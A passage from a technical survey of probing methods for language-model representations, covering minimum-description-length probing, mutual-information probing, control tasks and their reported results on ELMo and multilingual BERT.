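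Voita and Titov trained probes to minimise this total directly. They used a network-compression method that Louizos and colleagues published in 2017, with priors that favour removing whole neurons. The number of neurons left after training indicates how large a probe the task needed. The resulting codelength is an upper bound on the ideal Bayesian one, because β comes from a limited family of distributions. Blier and Ollivier note that the two are equal only when β is the exact posterior, the distribution over weights that the prior and the labels jointly imply.

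### The online code

The online code, also called prequential, is a way to avoid sending weights at all. Alice and Bob agree in advance on the form of the probe, its training procedure, the random seed and a series of points t₁ < t₂ < … < n that divide the data into blocks. Alice sends the first block with the uniform code. Both of them then train the same probe on that block, and because they share the seed and the procedure, they get the same weights. Alice uses this probe to encode the second block. They retrain on both blocks, she encodes the third, and so on until Bob has every label:

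L(online) = t₁ log₂ K − Σₛ log₂ p_θₛ(labels of block s + 1 | their representations),

where θₛ are the weights after training on the first s blocks.

Suppose there are 16 binary labels and the blocks end at 2, 4, 8 and 16. The table compares two representations, and its probabilities are those the probe gives to the correct label. With the first representation, the probe learns quickly. With the second, it is still at chance after four labels and improves only after eight.

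| Labels sent | Quick: probability | Bits | Slow: probability | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | uniform code | 2.00 | uniform code | 2.00 |
| 3–4 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.5 | 2.00 |
| 5–8 | 0.9 | 0.61 | 0.5 | 4.00 |
| 9–16 | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.8 | 2.58 |
| Total | | 3.8 | | 10.6 |

The uniform code takes 16 bits. Suppose that both probes, once trained on all 16 labels, give each correct label a probability of 0.97. Encoding the labels with either trained probe would then take only 0.7 bits, and the probes might well have identical accuracy. The online code would still be longer for the probe that needed many more examples to reach that probability.

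Voita and Titov, like Blier and Ollivier before them, take the model's description length to be the online codelength minus the number of bits needed to encode the labels with the finished probe. In the example, that is 3.1 bits for the quick representation and 9.9 for the slow one. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) describes the same quantity as an area. If you plot the loss on the next label against the number of labels already sent, the model's description length is the area between this curve and the level at which it flattens out.

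Calling this difference a model cost needs some justification, because every bit of the online message encodes a label and none encodes a weight. *Does Compression Imply Generalization* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) proves that the difference is, on average, at least as large as the description length of the trained weights, provided that the network fits its training labels almost perfectly. In the paper's experiments on two sets of small photographs, the difference also tracked the network's generalization error, with correlations above 0.9. Some probes can't fit their labels that well. For instance, no probe on ELMo's word-level vectors can fit all the tags of a word that is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb. For such vectors, calling the difference a model cost remains informal.

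### Real tags and random tags

Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's tagging experiment on ELMo, including the control task with random tags. They used the default MLP probe, which has two hidden layers of 1,000 units. The variational version needed a different loss, and the online version needed ten rounds of training, on 0.1% of the data, then 0.2%, 0.4% and so on up to 50%. Voita and Titov's accuracies differ slightly from Hewitt and Liang's because they measured accuracy on the test set, having already used the development set to decide when to stop training. Each cell in the table lists the result for real tags first and random tags second.

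| ELMo layer | Accuracy (%) | Variational codelength (kbits) | Online codelength (kbits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (word-level vectors) | 93.7 / 96.3 | 163 / 267 | 173 / 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 85 / 470 | 96 / 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 103 / 612 | 115 / 717 |

At layer 1, the probe is 5.6 points more accurate on the real tags than on the random ones. The variational code uses 0.09 bits per word for the real tags and 0.51 for the random ones, more than five times as many. At layer 0, the probe is more accurate on the random tags, but encoding them still takes a message over 1.6 times as long as encoding the real ones.

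Voita and Titov summarise the result at layer 0 as "MDL is correct, accuracy is not", which seems too harsh on accuracy. A word-level vector identifies the word, and the word always determines its random tag but only usually determines its real one, so the probe can predict the random tags better. Accuracy doesn't measure how hard the tags were to learn. Part of the codelength for the real tags is uncertainty that no probe could remove, because some words are ambiguous, while the codelength for the random tags comes almost entirely from storing arbitrary tags one by one.

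The sizes of the pruned probes show where that description length comes from. Each probe started with 1,024 inputs and two hidden layers of 1,000 units. The table gives the number of inputs and hidden units that remained after training, and the number of weights that connect them to each other and to the 45 outputs.

| Layer | Real tags | Weights | Random tags | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 406–33–49 | 17,000 | 427–214–137 | 127,000 |
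| 1 | 664–55–35 | 40,000 | 824–272–260 | 307,000 |
| 2 | 750–75–41 | 61,000 | 815–308–481 | 421,000 |

At every layer, the random tags need a probe with about seven times as many weights as the real tags do. Even the real-tag probes use far fewer bits than their size suggests. At layer 1, the entire message for the real tags, including the labels, comes to about two bits per surviving weight. Training determines the probe's size, so there is no need to search for one.

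Some of the gap in codelength between real and random tags would appear with any representation, so it is not a finding about ELMo. The control task draws a tag for each word type independently, so no representation can supply the information in the draws. If the training text had 40,000 distinct words and each draw carried 4 bits, any code would need at least about 160,000 bits on average to send the random tags. Real tags have no such minimum, because words with similar vectors tend to have similar tags and one rule can cover many of them. This part of the gap shows that codelength reflects memorisation, as it should and as accuracy did not. The comparison between layers is more informative about the network, because the labels are the same each time. The random tags take 267 kbits to encode at layer 0 and 612 at layer 2, so the identity of a word must be harder to read off the higher layer.

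### How stable the result is

Voita and Titov then tried ten probe settings, with one or two hidden layers of 1,000, 500, 250, 100 or 50 units each. The table gives the lowest and highest values over all ten.

| | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, real tags | 93.5–93.7 | 97.5–97.8 | 97.0–97.3 |
| Accuracy, random tags | 92.7–97.2 | 82.0–92.7 | 75.0–89.4 |
| Variational, real tags | 159–163 | 82–85 | 99–103 |
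| Variational, random tags | 254–336 | 468–648 | 611–875 |
| Online, real tags | 163–173 | 87–96 | 107–116 |
| Online, random tags | 275–438 | 477–790 | 696–1,016 |

At layer 0, the probe is more accurate on the random tags than on the real tags in eight of the ten settings, all except the two with 50 units per layer. Both codes give the real tags the shorter message in all ten. Voita and Titov conclude that codelength does not require a search for settings, and their table supports this for the question of which task is easier.

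They also write that accuracy changes greatly with the settings while the MDL results are stable. The table supports this less well. Both measures barely change on real tags but change a lot on random tags, where the online codelength at layer 1 rises from 477 to 790 kbits as the probe shrinks and has less room to memorize arbitrary tags. Real tags keep the shorter codelength across settings, but the ratio of random to real codelength, which could be reported as a kind of selectivity, rises from 5.4 with the largest one-layer probe at layer 1 to 8.8 with the smallest.

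The test with random seeds is more convincing. Voita and Titov trained the default probe with five seeds. Layer 1 was more accurate than layer 2 with seed 1 (97.48% to 97.31%) but less accurate with seed 0 (97.38% to 97.48%). The two layers' codelengths differed clearly with every seed. One likely reason is that codelength depends on the probe's probabilities for 950,028 training words, while accuracy depends only on whether its top guesses are right for 56,684 test words. Layer 2's extra 19 kbits in the online code amount to only 0.02 bits per word, which is easy to miss when comparing only top guesses.

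Voita and Titov also draw support from the agreement between the two codes. On real tags, the online code is never more than 14% longer than the variational one. They infer that a probe's ability to do well with few examples and its ability to do well with few weights both reflect the strength of the regularity in the data. The codes rank the tasks and layers in the same order throughout. On random tags, however, the online code is up to 41% longer, with the largest differences at 100 units per layer, so the two code lengths are not interchangeable.

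Blier and Ollivier had found much larger differences between the two codes on images. For MNIST, where the uniform code takes 199 kbits, their best variational code took 22.2 kbits and their best online code 4.10. For CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the figures were 166, 89.0 and 45.3. They saw no obvious reason to expect such a gap. Under strong assumptions about the model and the data, the two-part, Bayesian and online codes all approach the same length as the data grow, and the variational code's length is an upper bound on the Bayesian code's. Deep networks violate those assumptions. Voita and Titov speculate that the particular variational method caused the gap. It may also matter that Blier and Ollivier trained whole image classifiers, while Voita and Titov trained only small networks on ELMo's features, but neither paper tests this.

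### The choice of prior

In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel and colleagues object that the variational result depends on the prior, and that the method gives no way to tell which prior is right. They show that, for a linear probe, a prior over the weight matrix amounts to a penalty on complex matrices, so the choice of prior determines what counts as complex. (Their derivation equates the square of the nuclear norm, which is the sum of a matrix's singular values, with the sum of the squared weights. This holds only for matrices of rank one, but the objection doesn't depend on it.) They write that a researcher can always "hack" the prior to favour probes that nobody would call simple.

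The single weight from above, whose β has mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5, shows how large the effect can be. It takes 3.3 bits to encode under a prior with standard deviation 1, 2.0 bits if the prior's standard deviation is 2, and 11.5 bits if it is 0.5. A researcher could also centre the prior on the weights that solve tagging from BERT's vectors. Encoding the probe's weights would then take close to zero bits for BERT, and any other network would look worse.

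Blier and Ollivier doubted that the prior explained why their variational codes were so long, because they had tried bell-shaped priors of several widths and a second type of prior, with similar results. This is somewhat reassuring, but the results come from image classifiers, and their final width of 0.05 was the one that gave the shortest codes. Voita and Titov's ten settings don't address the objection, because they vary the size of the probe, not the type of prior.

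One remedy is to let Alice choose the prior and count the bits needed to describe it. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025), which is about description length for transformers in general, defines such a code. Alice first sends the prior's parameters and then proceeds as in the ordinary variational code. If thousands of weights share a single width, sending it adds very few bits, and the choice of width no longer needs to be justified. Describing a prior centred on the solution would take about as many bits as describing the solution itself. Alice and Bob still have to agree on how to encode the prior's parameters, but there are few of them, so this choice should matter much less.

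The other reply is to use the online code, which needs no prior over weights. This helps in practice because a researcher can run it with the standard probe and its usual training. But the training procedure then partly determines the code length, as the prior did. Grünwald and Roos give a small example in which the correspondence is exact. The labels are coin flips, and after m flips with m₁ heads, the online code predicts heads next with probability (m₁ + ½)/(m + 1). This code has the same length, on every sequence, as the Bayesian code with Jeffreys' prior on the coin's bias. Adding 1 to the count instead of ½ and dividing by m + 2 gives the code for a uniform prior on the bias. Four heads in a row take 1.9 bits with the first rule and 2.3 with the second.

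Nobody can write down the equivalent prior for a neural probe, but the starting weights, the learning rate and the stopping rule all affect which patterns it picks up first. Blier and Ollivier ran the online code on CIFAR10 twice with the same image network, once plain and once with two standard training aids (randomly altered copies of the images and normalisation of the network's internal signals), and the codelengths differed noticeably. Someone could also game the online code by starting the probe from weights that already solve the task. Still, most researchers use a default training procedure that they did not design for one particular representation, which is harder to say of a prior over weights.

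The description length also depends on the choice of blocks. In the example with 16 labels, suppose that the blocks end at 8 and 16 instead of at 2, 4, 8 and 16. The first eight labels now take 8 bits with either representation, and the totals become 8.6 and 10.6. The gap between the quick and the slow representation shrinks from 6.7 bits to 2.0, even though neither representation has changed. Voita and Titov's first block, of about 950 words, is small enough to avoid most of this problem. It takes up 5 of the 96 kbits for real tags at layer 1. But a probe with hundreds of thousands of weights may do badly after so few examples, which Blier and Ollivier call the catch-up phenomenon. One of their networks encoded new CIFAR10 labels in fewer bits than the uniform code after 1,000 examples, but its total was not lower until 5,000. They reduced the problem by letting Alice switch between models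 as the data grow.

The reported codelength may also leave out bits that a real message would need. Voita and Titov's standard probes stop training when the loss on the development set stops improving. If the online probes do the same, Bob needs the 40,117 development labels before he can reproduce any of them. Sending those labels with the uniform code would take 215 kbits, more than twice the reported codelength for real tags at layer 1. This would add the same number of bits for every layer, so it would not change their order. Voita and Titov say their aim is a theoretical length, not a working compression scheme.

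### Later uses

Heidenreich and Williams (2022), in *EigenNoise*, later used description length to compare word vectors rather than the layers of a language model. They built vectors without any training text, from a formula that assumes words occur next to each other independently, and compared them with random vectors and with GloVe, a set of vectors trained on a large corpus. When they kept the vectors fixed, as in ordinary probing, their vectors gave longer codes than the random ones. When they trained the vectors along with the probe, the codelength for their vectors more than halved and approached GloVe's, while the codelength for the random vectors barely fell. The second comparison is a sensible test of an initialization, but it doesn't measure what the original vectors encode, because training changes them while the labels are being sent.

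*Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026) applies the online code to Chronos, a time-series model. Instead of retraining from scratch for each block, it updates a single probe continuously, mixing older examples with new ones. It also uses a control task, with the strict standard that the control labels' codelength should be about equal to the uniform code's or longer. Voita and Titov's control task would fail this standard. At layer 1, the online code takes 515 kbits to encode their random tags, against 5,095 for the uniform code, because the same words recur and a probe that has stored a word's tag can reuse it. The standard makes more sense for labels drawn separately for each example, which no code can compress.

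In *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2026) probe highlight explanations, which score each word of a model's input by how much it contributed to the answer. They wanted to know whether these scores reveal where an answer came from. For instance, they asked where the football club Newport County has its headquarters and supplied a passage claiming that it is in Ankara. The model can answer from the passage or from what it learned in training. They took the five highest scores in the passage for each question and trained a probe to predict from them which source the model had used. They rate each explanation method by the average online codelength per question, in bits, and lower is better. They chose codelength because their other measure, an estimate of mutual information, does not penalize complexity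 and overfits easily.

Sun and colleagues tested four explanation methods on five models, from GPT2-XL to Qwen2.5-7B, and four datasets. The codelengths and the mutual information showed similar trends. When the passage contradicted the model's own knowledge, feature ablation, which deletes one word at a time and records the change in the output, usually did best, but its results varied a lot. Their own method, MechLight, came second. Attention heads are units that move information between words, and MechLight takes its scores from the attention of the head that pushes the output most towards the answer. Integrated gradients, a method based on derivatives of the output, and plain attention scores left about 91% of the uncertainty in place. When the probe had to tell which of two passages the model had used, MechLight did best.

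MechLight's result needs some caution because the method picks a different kind of head depending on whether the model answered from the passage or from memory, which is the label the probe has to predict. The probe may therefore be detecting which kind of head the scores came from. A short codelength doesn't rule this out, because a label that has leaked into the representation is easy to extract and so gives a short codelength.

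The codelengths are also hard to compare across datasets. If a model answers from the passage nine times out of ten, a probe that ignores the explanation needs only 0.47 bits per question, compared with 1 bit when the two sources are equally common. Sun and colleagues correct for this in their mutual information by dividing it by the entropy of the labels, but they report the codelength uncorrected. Comparisons between explanation methods on the same questions are unaffected.

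## Mutual information and the case for the most accurate probe

Voita and Titov include the probe's complexity, measured in bits, in their score. Pimentel and colleagues argued in April 2020 that researchers should not penalize complexity and should use the best probe they can train, however large. The purpose of probing is to find out how much information a representation contains about a linguistic property. They considered the mutual information between the two the natural measure of this, and a better probe estimates it more closely.

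### A probe's loss as a bound

Let T be a word's tag and R its representation. Their mutual information is

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R),

the uncertainty about the tag before seeing the vector minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards. In the English treebank that Pimentel and colleagues used, H(T) is 3.61 bits. A vector that settled every tag would have 3.61 bits of mutual information with it, and a vector unrelated to the tag would have none.

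Nobody can compute H(T | R) directly, because that requires the true probability p(t | r) of each tag given each vector. A probe supplies an estimate, q(t | r), and its expected cross-entropy is too high by the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two:

H_q(T | R) = H(T | R) + KL(p ‖ q).

Since the divergence is never negative, I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R). If a probe on BERT's English vectors has a cross-entropy of 0.50 bits, the vectors have at least 3.11 bits of information about the tag. If a better probe gets down to 0.23 bits, they have at least 3.38. Both statements can be true, but the better probe gives the tighter bound, so a simple probe has no advantage. (The "best" probe here is the one with the lowest cross-entropy, which isn't always the most accurate one.)

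Pimentel and colleagues rejected Hewitt and Liang's question because they saw "no difference" between the probe learning the task and the representation encoding the structure. A probe can't create information about a word in a new sentence. If the vectors were noise, unrelated to the text, even an enormous probe would need at least 3.61 bits per tag on average, so any improvement on that has to come from the vectors.

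This is correct, but to tag a new word, a probe needs both the word's vector and a rule, learned from labelled examples, that links vectors to tags. Mutual information doesn't measure how hard that rule is to learn, because H(T | R) uses the true p(t | r). A representation whose rule takes ten examples to learn can have the same mutual information with the tags as one whose rule takes a million. Hewitt and Liang were worried about where the rule comes from.

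### The sentence and its vectors

The data-processing inequality says that no function of a representation has more information about the tag than the representation itself:

I(T; R) ≥ I(T; c(R)) for any function c.

Anyone who has R can compute c(R), so they can predict the tag at least as well as someone who has only c(R). If c is invertible, R and c(R) are equally informative about the tag, because each can be computed from the other. Alain and Bengio's example is a picture of a lion and its hex dump.

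Pimentel and colleagues applied this to BERT. They assumed that every word in context gets a unique vector, so no two sentences produce the same sequence of vectors and BERT has an inverse, BERT⁻¹, that turns the vectors back into the sentence S. Then

I(T; S) ≥ I(T; BERT(S)) ≥ I(T; BERT⁻¹(BERT(S))) = I(T; S).

Both inequalities follow from the data-processing inequality, applied once to BERT and once to its inverse. The first and last quantities are the same, so the middle one must equal them. BERT's vectors therefore have exactly as much information about syntax as the sentence does.

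The proof uses nothing about BERT except that it has an inverse, so it applies to untrained networks too, as Hewitt and Liang's argument about lossless representations did. Measured by mutual information, any two contextual networks with inverses therefore encode the same amount of syntax, and a researcher doesn't need an experiment to compare them. Their probes' cross-entropies may still differ, but since H(T | R) is the same for both networks, the difference must come from the divergence term, apart from sampling noise in the test set. That term measures how far each probe falls short of the best possible predictor.

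### Whether the vectors are unique

There are far more possible vectors than sentences, which makes it plausible that BERT gives different sentences different vectors. The difference in number doesn't prove this, because BERT doesn't draw its vectors at random, and some of its components, such as layer normalisation, map different vectors to the same output.

In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) gave a proof for decoder-only transformers, which read text from left to right and predict the next word. The proof treats the squared distance between the final vectors of two different prompts as a function of the network's weights.

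1. The function is real-analytic, which means that a power series describes it near every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of volume zero.
2. It isn't zero everywhere, because one can choose weights by hand that give the two prompts different vectors. For instance, one attention head can copy the first word on which the prompts differ into the final vector.
3. Randomly drawn starting weights fall in a set of volume zero with probability zero. With a limit on prompt length there are finitely many pairs of prompts, so this holds for all of them at once.
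4. A step of gradient descent is locally invertible almost everywhere, so training can't squeeze the distribution of weights into the set where collisions happen.

They also looked for collisions, meaning pairs of prompts with the same final vector. They compared 100,000 prompts, about five billion pairs, and found none in any model or layer. They then took the ten prompts with the closest vectors, appended every word in the vocabulary to each, and found none among 343 billion pairs per model.

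The theorem does not cover BERT, which reads in both directions. The left-to-right models that it does cover raise a different problem for probing single words, because a word's vector depends only on that word and the words before it. "Love" therefore gets the same vector in "love is blind" and "love your neighbour", although it is a noun in one and a verb in the other. The 2020 paper's assumption that every word in every sentence has its own vector is false for these models. The whole sequence of vectors still identifies the sentence, but one word's vector may contain less information about its tag than the sentence does. Even so, mutual information does not measure the network. If each beginning of a sentence has a unique vector, mutual information measures how much one can know about the tag before reading the rest, which is again a fact about the language.

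The counting argument also assumes unlimited numerical precision. The standard version of BERT uses vectors of 768 numbers with 32 bits each, which have at most 2^24,576 possible values, so infinitely many sentences can't all have different vectors. But multilingual BERT accepts at most 512 word pieces from a vocabulary of about 120,000, which makes fewer than 2^9,000 possible inputs, so limited precision doesn't force any two of them to share a vector.

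von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, tested precision directly on models from the LLaMA-3 and Qwen families. He found no collisions in his samples at full precision or when he rounded the internal vectors to 8 bits per number. At 4 bits he found a modest number, mostly in the deeper layers. Nikolaou and colleagues found none at 4 bits either, but they had rounded the weights and not the vectors. Both papers cover only finite sets of prompts, and von Strauss notes that low-precision training steps and the clipping of gradients fall outside the theory.

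The assumption therefore seems safe for ordinary sentences at ordinary precision. Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that when probes fail, "it is not because the information is missing". Their algorithm rebuilt 100 prompts of 20 tokens each from GPT-2 small's vectors without error, in about 28 seconds on average. But the algorithm had access to GPT-2 itself and to the vectors for every position, and it ran the model on candidate words until one produced a matching vector. A probe has only vectors and labelled examples. The mutual information is the same whether two prompts' vectors are far apart or differ only in the third decimal place, but the distance can matter a lot to a probe. Von Strauss found that the closest pairs of vectors tend to get relatively closer as prompts get longer.

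### Control functions and gain

If the total is the same for every contextual network, one can still ask how much of it comes from context. Pimentel and colleagues compare a representation with a version of itself from which a control function c has stripped something. They call the difference the gain:

G = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R)) = H(T | c(R)) − H(T | R).

The control functions remove context from the representation. If every word in context has its own vector, some function id maps that vector back to the word. A lookup table e then gives the word a type-level vector, so c(R) = e(id(R)). In practice, the researcher knows the word and looks it up directly. By the data-processing inequality, the gain can't be negative. It equals the conditional mutual information I(T; R | c(R)), which is the information about T that R adds to the control.

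Suppose "blind" were an adjective three times out of four and a verb otherwise. A reader who knows only the word has 0.81 bits of uncertainty about its tag. If the sentence always determines the tag, the gain for "blind" is 0.81 bits. The gain is zero for a word that is always a noun.

Pimentel and colleagues calculated the gain for perfect probes. The sentence S can replace the vector, and if each word has its own type-level vector, the word W can replace the control. The gain is then I(T; S) − I(T; W) = I(T; S | W), the information the sentence gives about a word's tag beyond what the word itself gives. BERT no longer appears in the formula, and they write that a perfect probe "provides insights about language and not about the actual representations".

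### Eleven languages

They ran the experiment anyway, with multilingual BERT and treebanks from the Universal Dependencies project, which annotates many languages using the same scheme. For each estimate they trained 50 MLPs, choosing the number of layers, the hidden size and the dropout at random. They kept the MLP with the lowest cross-entropy on validation data and reported its cross-entropy on the test set. One control used fastText vectors trained on the language in question. The other, which they call one-hot, started with a random vector for each word and trained it along with the probe.

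The table gives the uncertainty, in bits, that remains with each representation, and the gain of BERT over fastText. Percentages are shares of the labels' entropy, which is 2.73 to 3.61 bits for tags and 3.64 to 4.48 bits for dependency labels.

| Language | Training words | Tags: BERT | fastText | Gain | Labels: BERT | fastText | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | 1,173,281 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.02 (0.5%) | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.17 (4.1%) |
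| Korean | 295,899 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.27 (8.8%) | 0.40 | 0.76 | 0.36 (8.7%) |
| English | 203,762 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.16 (4.4%) | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.55 (12.2%) |
| Finnish | 162,584 | 0.25 | 0.19 | −0.06 (−2.0%) | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.10 (2.2%) |
| Urdu | 108,674 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.09 (2.8%) | 0.63 | 0.93 | 0.30 (8.0%) |
| Indonesian | 97,495 | 0.38 | 0.35 | −0.03 (−0.8%) | 0.77 | 1.13 | 0.36 (8.6%) |
| Basque | 72,869 | 0.36 | 0.29 | −0.06 (−2.0%) | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.13 (3.1%) |
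| Turkish | 37,769 | 0.36 | 0.23 | −0.13 (−4.2%) | 1.12 | 1.17 | 0.05 (1.2%) |
| Tamil | 6,329 | 0.58 | 0.47 | −0.11 (−3.5%) | 1.17 | 1.23 | 0.06 (1.6%) |
| Telugu | 5,082 | 0.42 | 0.42 | −0.00 (−0.1%) | 1.09 | 1.31 | 0.23 (6.2%) |
| Marathi | 2,997 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.14 (4.4%) | 1.39 | 1.65 | 0.26 (6.5%) |

BERT outperforms fastText on part-of-speech tagging in only five of the eleven languages. It does better on dependency labels in all eleven, but by at most 12%. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that part-of-speech tagging isn't a very informative probing task, since words are mostly unambiguous, and that BERT doesn't seem to encode much more about syntax than a simple baseline does.

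The second conclusion depends on the choice of denominator. In English, fastText leaves 1.00 bits of uncertainty about the dependency label and BERT leaves 0.45. The 0.55-bit difference is 12% of the 4.48 bits in the labels, but more than half of the uncertainty fastText leaves, and accuracy rises from 78% to 91%. BERT's 4.03 bits of information about the label are 16% more than fastText's 3.48, rather than the "12% more information than the control" that the paper reports.

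### Why some gains came out negative

The true gain can't be below zero, and six of the tagging gains are. Pimentel and colleagues can only estimate it, by subtracting one probe's cross-entropy from another's, and each cross-entropy includes that probe's own error:

estimated gain = G + KL(control probe) − KL(BERT probe).

The estimate is negative when the BERT probe's approximation error is larger than the sum of the fastText probe's approximation error and the true gain. Training each probe as well as possible reduces both errors, but nobody can measure either one, and Pimentel and colleagues wrote that they had yet to find a remedy.

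Ambiguity may explain more of the negative gains than the finite training set, which the paper blames. Finnish has a negative gain with 162,584 training words, while Marathi has a positive one with 2,997, although Marathi's test set has only 412 words and the BERT probe got only about 16 more of them right. The paper also uses the treebanks to estimate H(T | W), the uncertainty that remains when the word is known but its context is not. This is the most that context could add. It is at most 0.16 bits in all six languages with negative gains, and between 0.26 and 0.48 in English, Urdu and Marathi. When the true gain is small, even a slight disadvantage for the BERT probe turns the estimate negative. The paper warns that its ambiguity estimates are too low for small treebanks, so this evidence is only suggestive for Tamil and Telugu.

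The other controls show how much of an estimated gain can come from probe error. If each word has its own vector, then fastText, one-hot and fixed random vectors all identify the word, so in theory they have the same information about the tag and should give the same gain. In English they left 0.39, 0.64 and 0.72 bits of uncertainty about the tag, which gives gains of 0.16, 0.41 and 0.48. Much of the difference probably comes from words that don't occur in the training set. fastText gives such a word a vector close to those of similar words, while a random vector doesn't help the probe. Pimentel and colleagues make the related point that learning a random lookup table would take a training set that contains every word in the language.

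### After the theorem

The advice to use the best probe is in tension with the theorem about BERT. The best probe gives the best estimate of I(T; R), but a perfect probe would make the divergence term zero, and every difference between contextual networks would disappear. The paper is more convincing as an argument against using mutual information to define "encodes" than as advice on choosing probes, and its authors come close to saying so. They call the search for syntax in contextual vectors "nonsensical" under their definition and say future work should pursue ease of extraction, which they allow may be what Hewitt and Liang meant. They leave ease undefined, but they reject defining it by the number of layers, because an MLP with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function if the layer is large enough.

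*A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, by Pimentel and Cotterell, traces the problem with mutual information to an assumption in its definition, that the reader knows the true probabilities. For a reader who has to learn them from limited data, processing can help and extra information can hurt. In their example, two variables, X and Y, are unrelated, but the reader starts out believing that they tend to match. The mutual information is zero, yet being told Y makes the reader's predictions of X worse. Pimentel and Cotterell also repeated the tagging experiment with training sets of increasing size. A probe extracted much less information from random vectors than from fastText, but in English the random vectors slowly caught up as the data grew, as they should if the true mutual information is the same for both. Their replacement measure depends on the amount of training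 data, and is one of several later definitions of ease of extraction.

*Bird's Eye* (Hou and Sachan, 2021) estimates mutual information without a classifier, because researchers disagreed about whether a classifier was probing or solving the task. It measures how much BERT's vectors reveal about a whole dependency tree. Hou and Sachan turned each tree into a set of vectors, one per word, and trained a small MLP, F, to give high scores to matching pairs of BERT vector and tree vector and low scores to mismatched pairs. The average of F over matching pairs, minus the logarithm of the average of e^F over mismatched pairs, is a lower bound on the mutual information. They rescaled the result so that 0 corresponds to random vectors and 1 to the tree vectors' information about themselves. By this measure, BERT encodes more about syntax than about a graph of the sentence's meaning.

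This doesn't seem to escape the problem. Like Pimentel and colleagues' probe, F is an MLP that learns from annotated examples and yields a bound that tightens as F improves. Hou and Sachan saw no need to test F on unseen sentences. But the bound holds for averages over the true distribution, so a network that memorises its training pairs could give an estimate above the true mutual information.

### The reply that the dichotomy is valid

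Zining Zhu and Frank Rudzicz, at the University of Toronto, defended Hewitt and Liang's question in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, published in November 2020. They accept the definition of probing as estimating mutual information and rearrange the same equation:

H_q(T | R) = H(T) − I(T; R) + KL(p ‖ q).

The entropy of the tags, H(T), doesn't depend on the network or the probe. So a probe's loss can be low because the representation has a lot of information about the tag, or because the probe has come close to the true p(t | r). "An Information Theoretic View on Selecting Linguistic Probes" identifies these with Hewitt and Liang's two alternatives, that the representation encodes the knowledge or that the probe has learned the task.

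English tags have 3.61 bits of entropy. If a representation has 3.4 bits of information about them and the probe's divergence from the true conditional distribution is 0.1 bits, the loss is 0.31. The loss is also 0.31 if the representation has 3.6 bits and the divergence is 0.3. The two cases can't be distinguished by loss alone, and in that sense the dichotomy is valid. Pimentel and colleagues denied a different dichotomy. They claimed that a low loss is impossible unless the representation contains the information, which follows from the same equation because the divergence can't be negative. By the uniqueness argument, I(T; R) is equal for two contextual networks, so their losses can differ only through the divergence.

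Zhu and Rudzicz also say that cross-entropy is not enough for choosing a probe. This seems wrong for a single representation, because H(T) and I(T; R) are then constants and the probe with the lowest cross-entropy also has the smallest divergence. The objection applies only to comparisons between representations.

### Whether the two controls are equivalent

Their second claim is that control tasks and control functions amount to the same thing. They measure selectivity in bits, as the cross-entropy on the control labels C minus the cross-entropy on the real ones. Expanding both terms gives

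H(C) − H(T) + I(T; R) − I(C; R) + KL(control) − KL(real).

They assume that the control labels are independent of the representation, so I(C; R) is a constant. Selectivity then equals I(T; R) minus an error, which is the difference between the two divergences plus a constant. The error in the estimated gain is also a difference between two divergences, but the probe on the control representation replaces the probe on control labels. In an appendix, they assume that both controls are perfectly random and that equally configured probes fit the real task equally well. The two errors then differ only by terms they call irrelevant, which depend on the label distributions and the randomisation.

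Hewitt and Liang's control labels aren't independent of the representation. Because the label is fixed for each word type, a vector that identifies the word determines it, and I(C; R) equals H(C). With that substitution, selectivity in bits becomes

KL(control) − KL(real) − H(T | R).

The last term is the same for every probe on a given representation. Probes differ in how much worse they learn the arbitrary labels than the real ones, which is what Hewitt and Liang set out to measure. Zhu and Rudzicz treat this difference as error in their derivation.

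The appendix also requires the control representation to have no information about the tag. Pimentel and colleagues' controls have a lot: in English, fastText leaves only 0.39 of the tag's 3.61 bits of entropy unexplained. If a control had none, the gain would equal I(T; R) and would no longer separate the contribution of context from that of the word.

The two criteria can also lead to different choices of probe. Hewitt and Liang's MLP with ten hidden units is much more selective than the one with 1,000, because it memorises far fewer random tags. Pimentel and colleagues would choose whichever has the lower cross-entropy on real tags.

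Zhu and Rudzicz tested the claim on part-of-speech tagging in English, French and Spanish, with multilingual BERT. They trained MLPs with more than 10,000 combinations of settings, each on the real task, a control task and a control function, and averaged the results over four random seeds. Under both criteria, stopping before about 24,000 training steps could make probes worse, a little weight decay tended to help, and probes with one hidden layer of 40 to 80 units tended to do better than linear ones.

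Zhu and Rudzicz then ranked the settings by selectivity and by gain and computed the Spearman correlation between the rankings, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. It was 0.16 for English, 0.09 for French and 0.14 for Spanish. They describe the criteria as highly correlated because these values are on a par with two "strong baselines", the correlations between accuracy and cross-entropy within each type of control. But the baselines range from 0.06 to 0.18, so they are weak too. The low correlations don't support the claim that the criteria agree. They don't prove that the criteria conflict either, because many of the settings may have produced nearly identical probes, whose order would be mostly noise.

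## Pareto probing and the choice of a complexity measure

In April 2020, Tiago Pimentel, Ryan Cotterell and colleagues recommended using the most accurate probe. Six months later, Pimentel and Cotterell published *Pareto Probing* with Naomi Saphra and Adina Williams. In it, they concede that the April definition makes probing pointless, because a perfect probe's result would depend only on the sentence, not on the representation. They also reject the opposite advice, to choose the simplest probe, and recommend training many probes of different complexity on each representation and comparing the full range of results.

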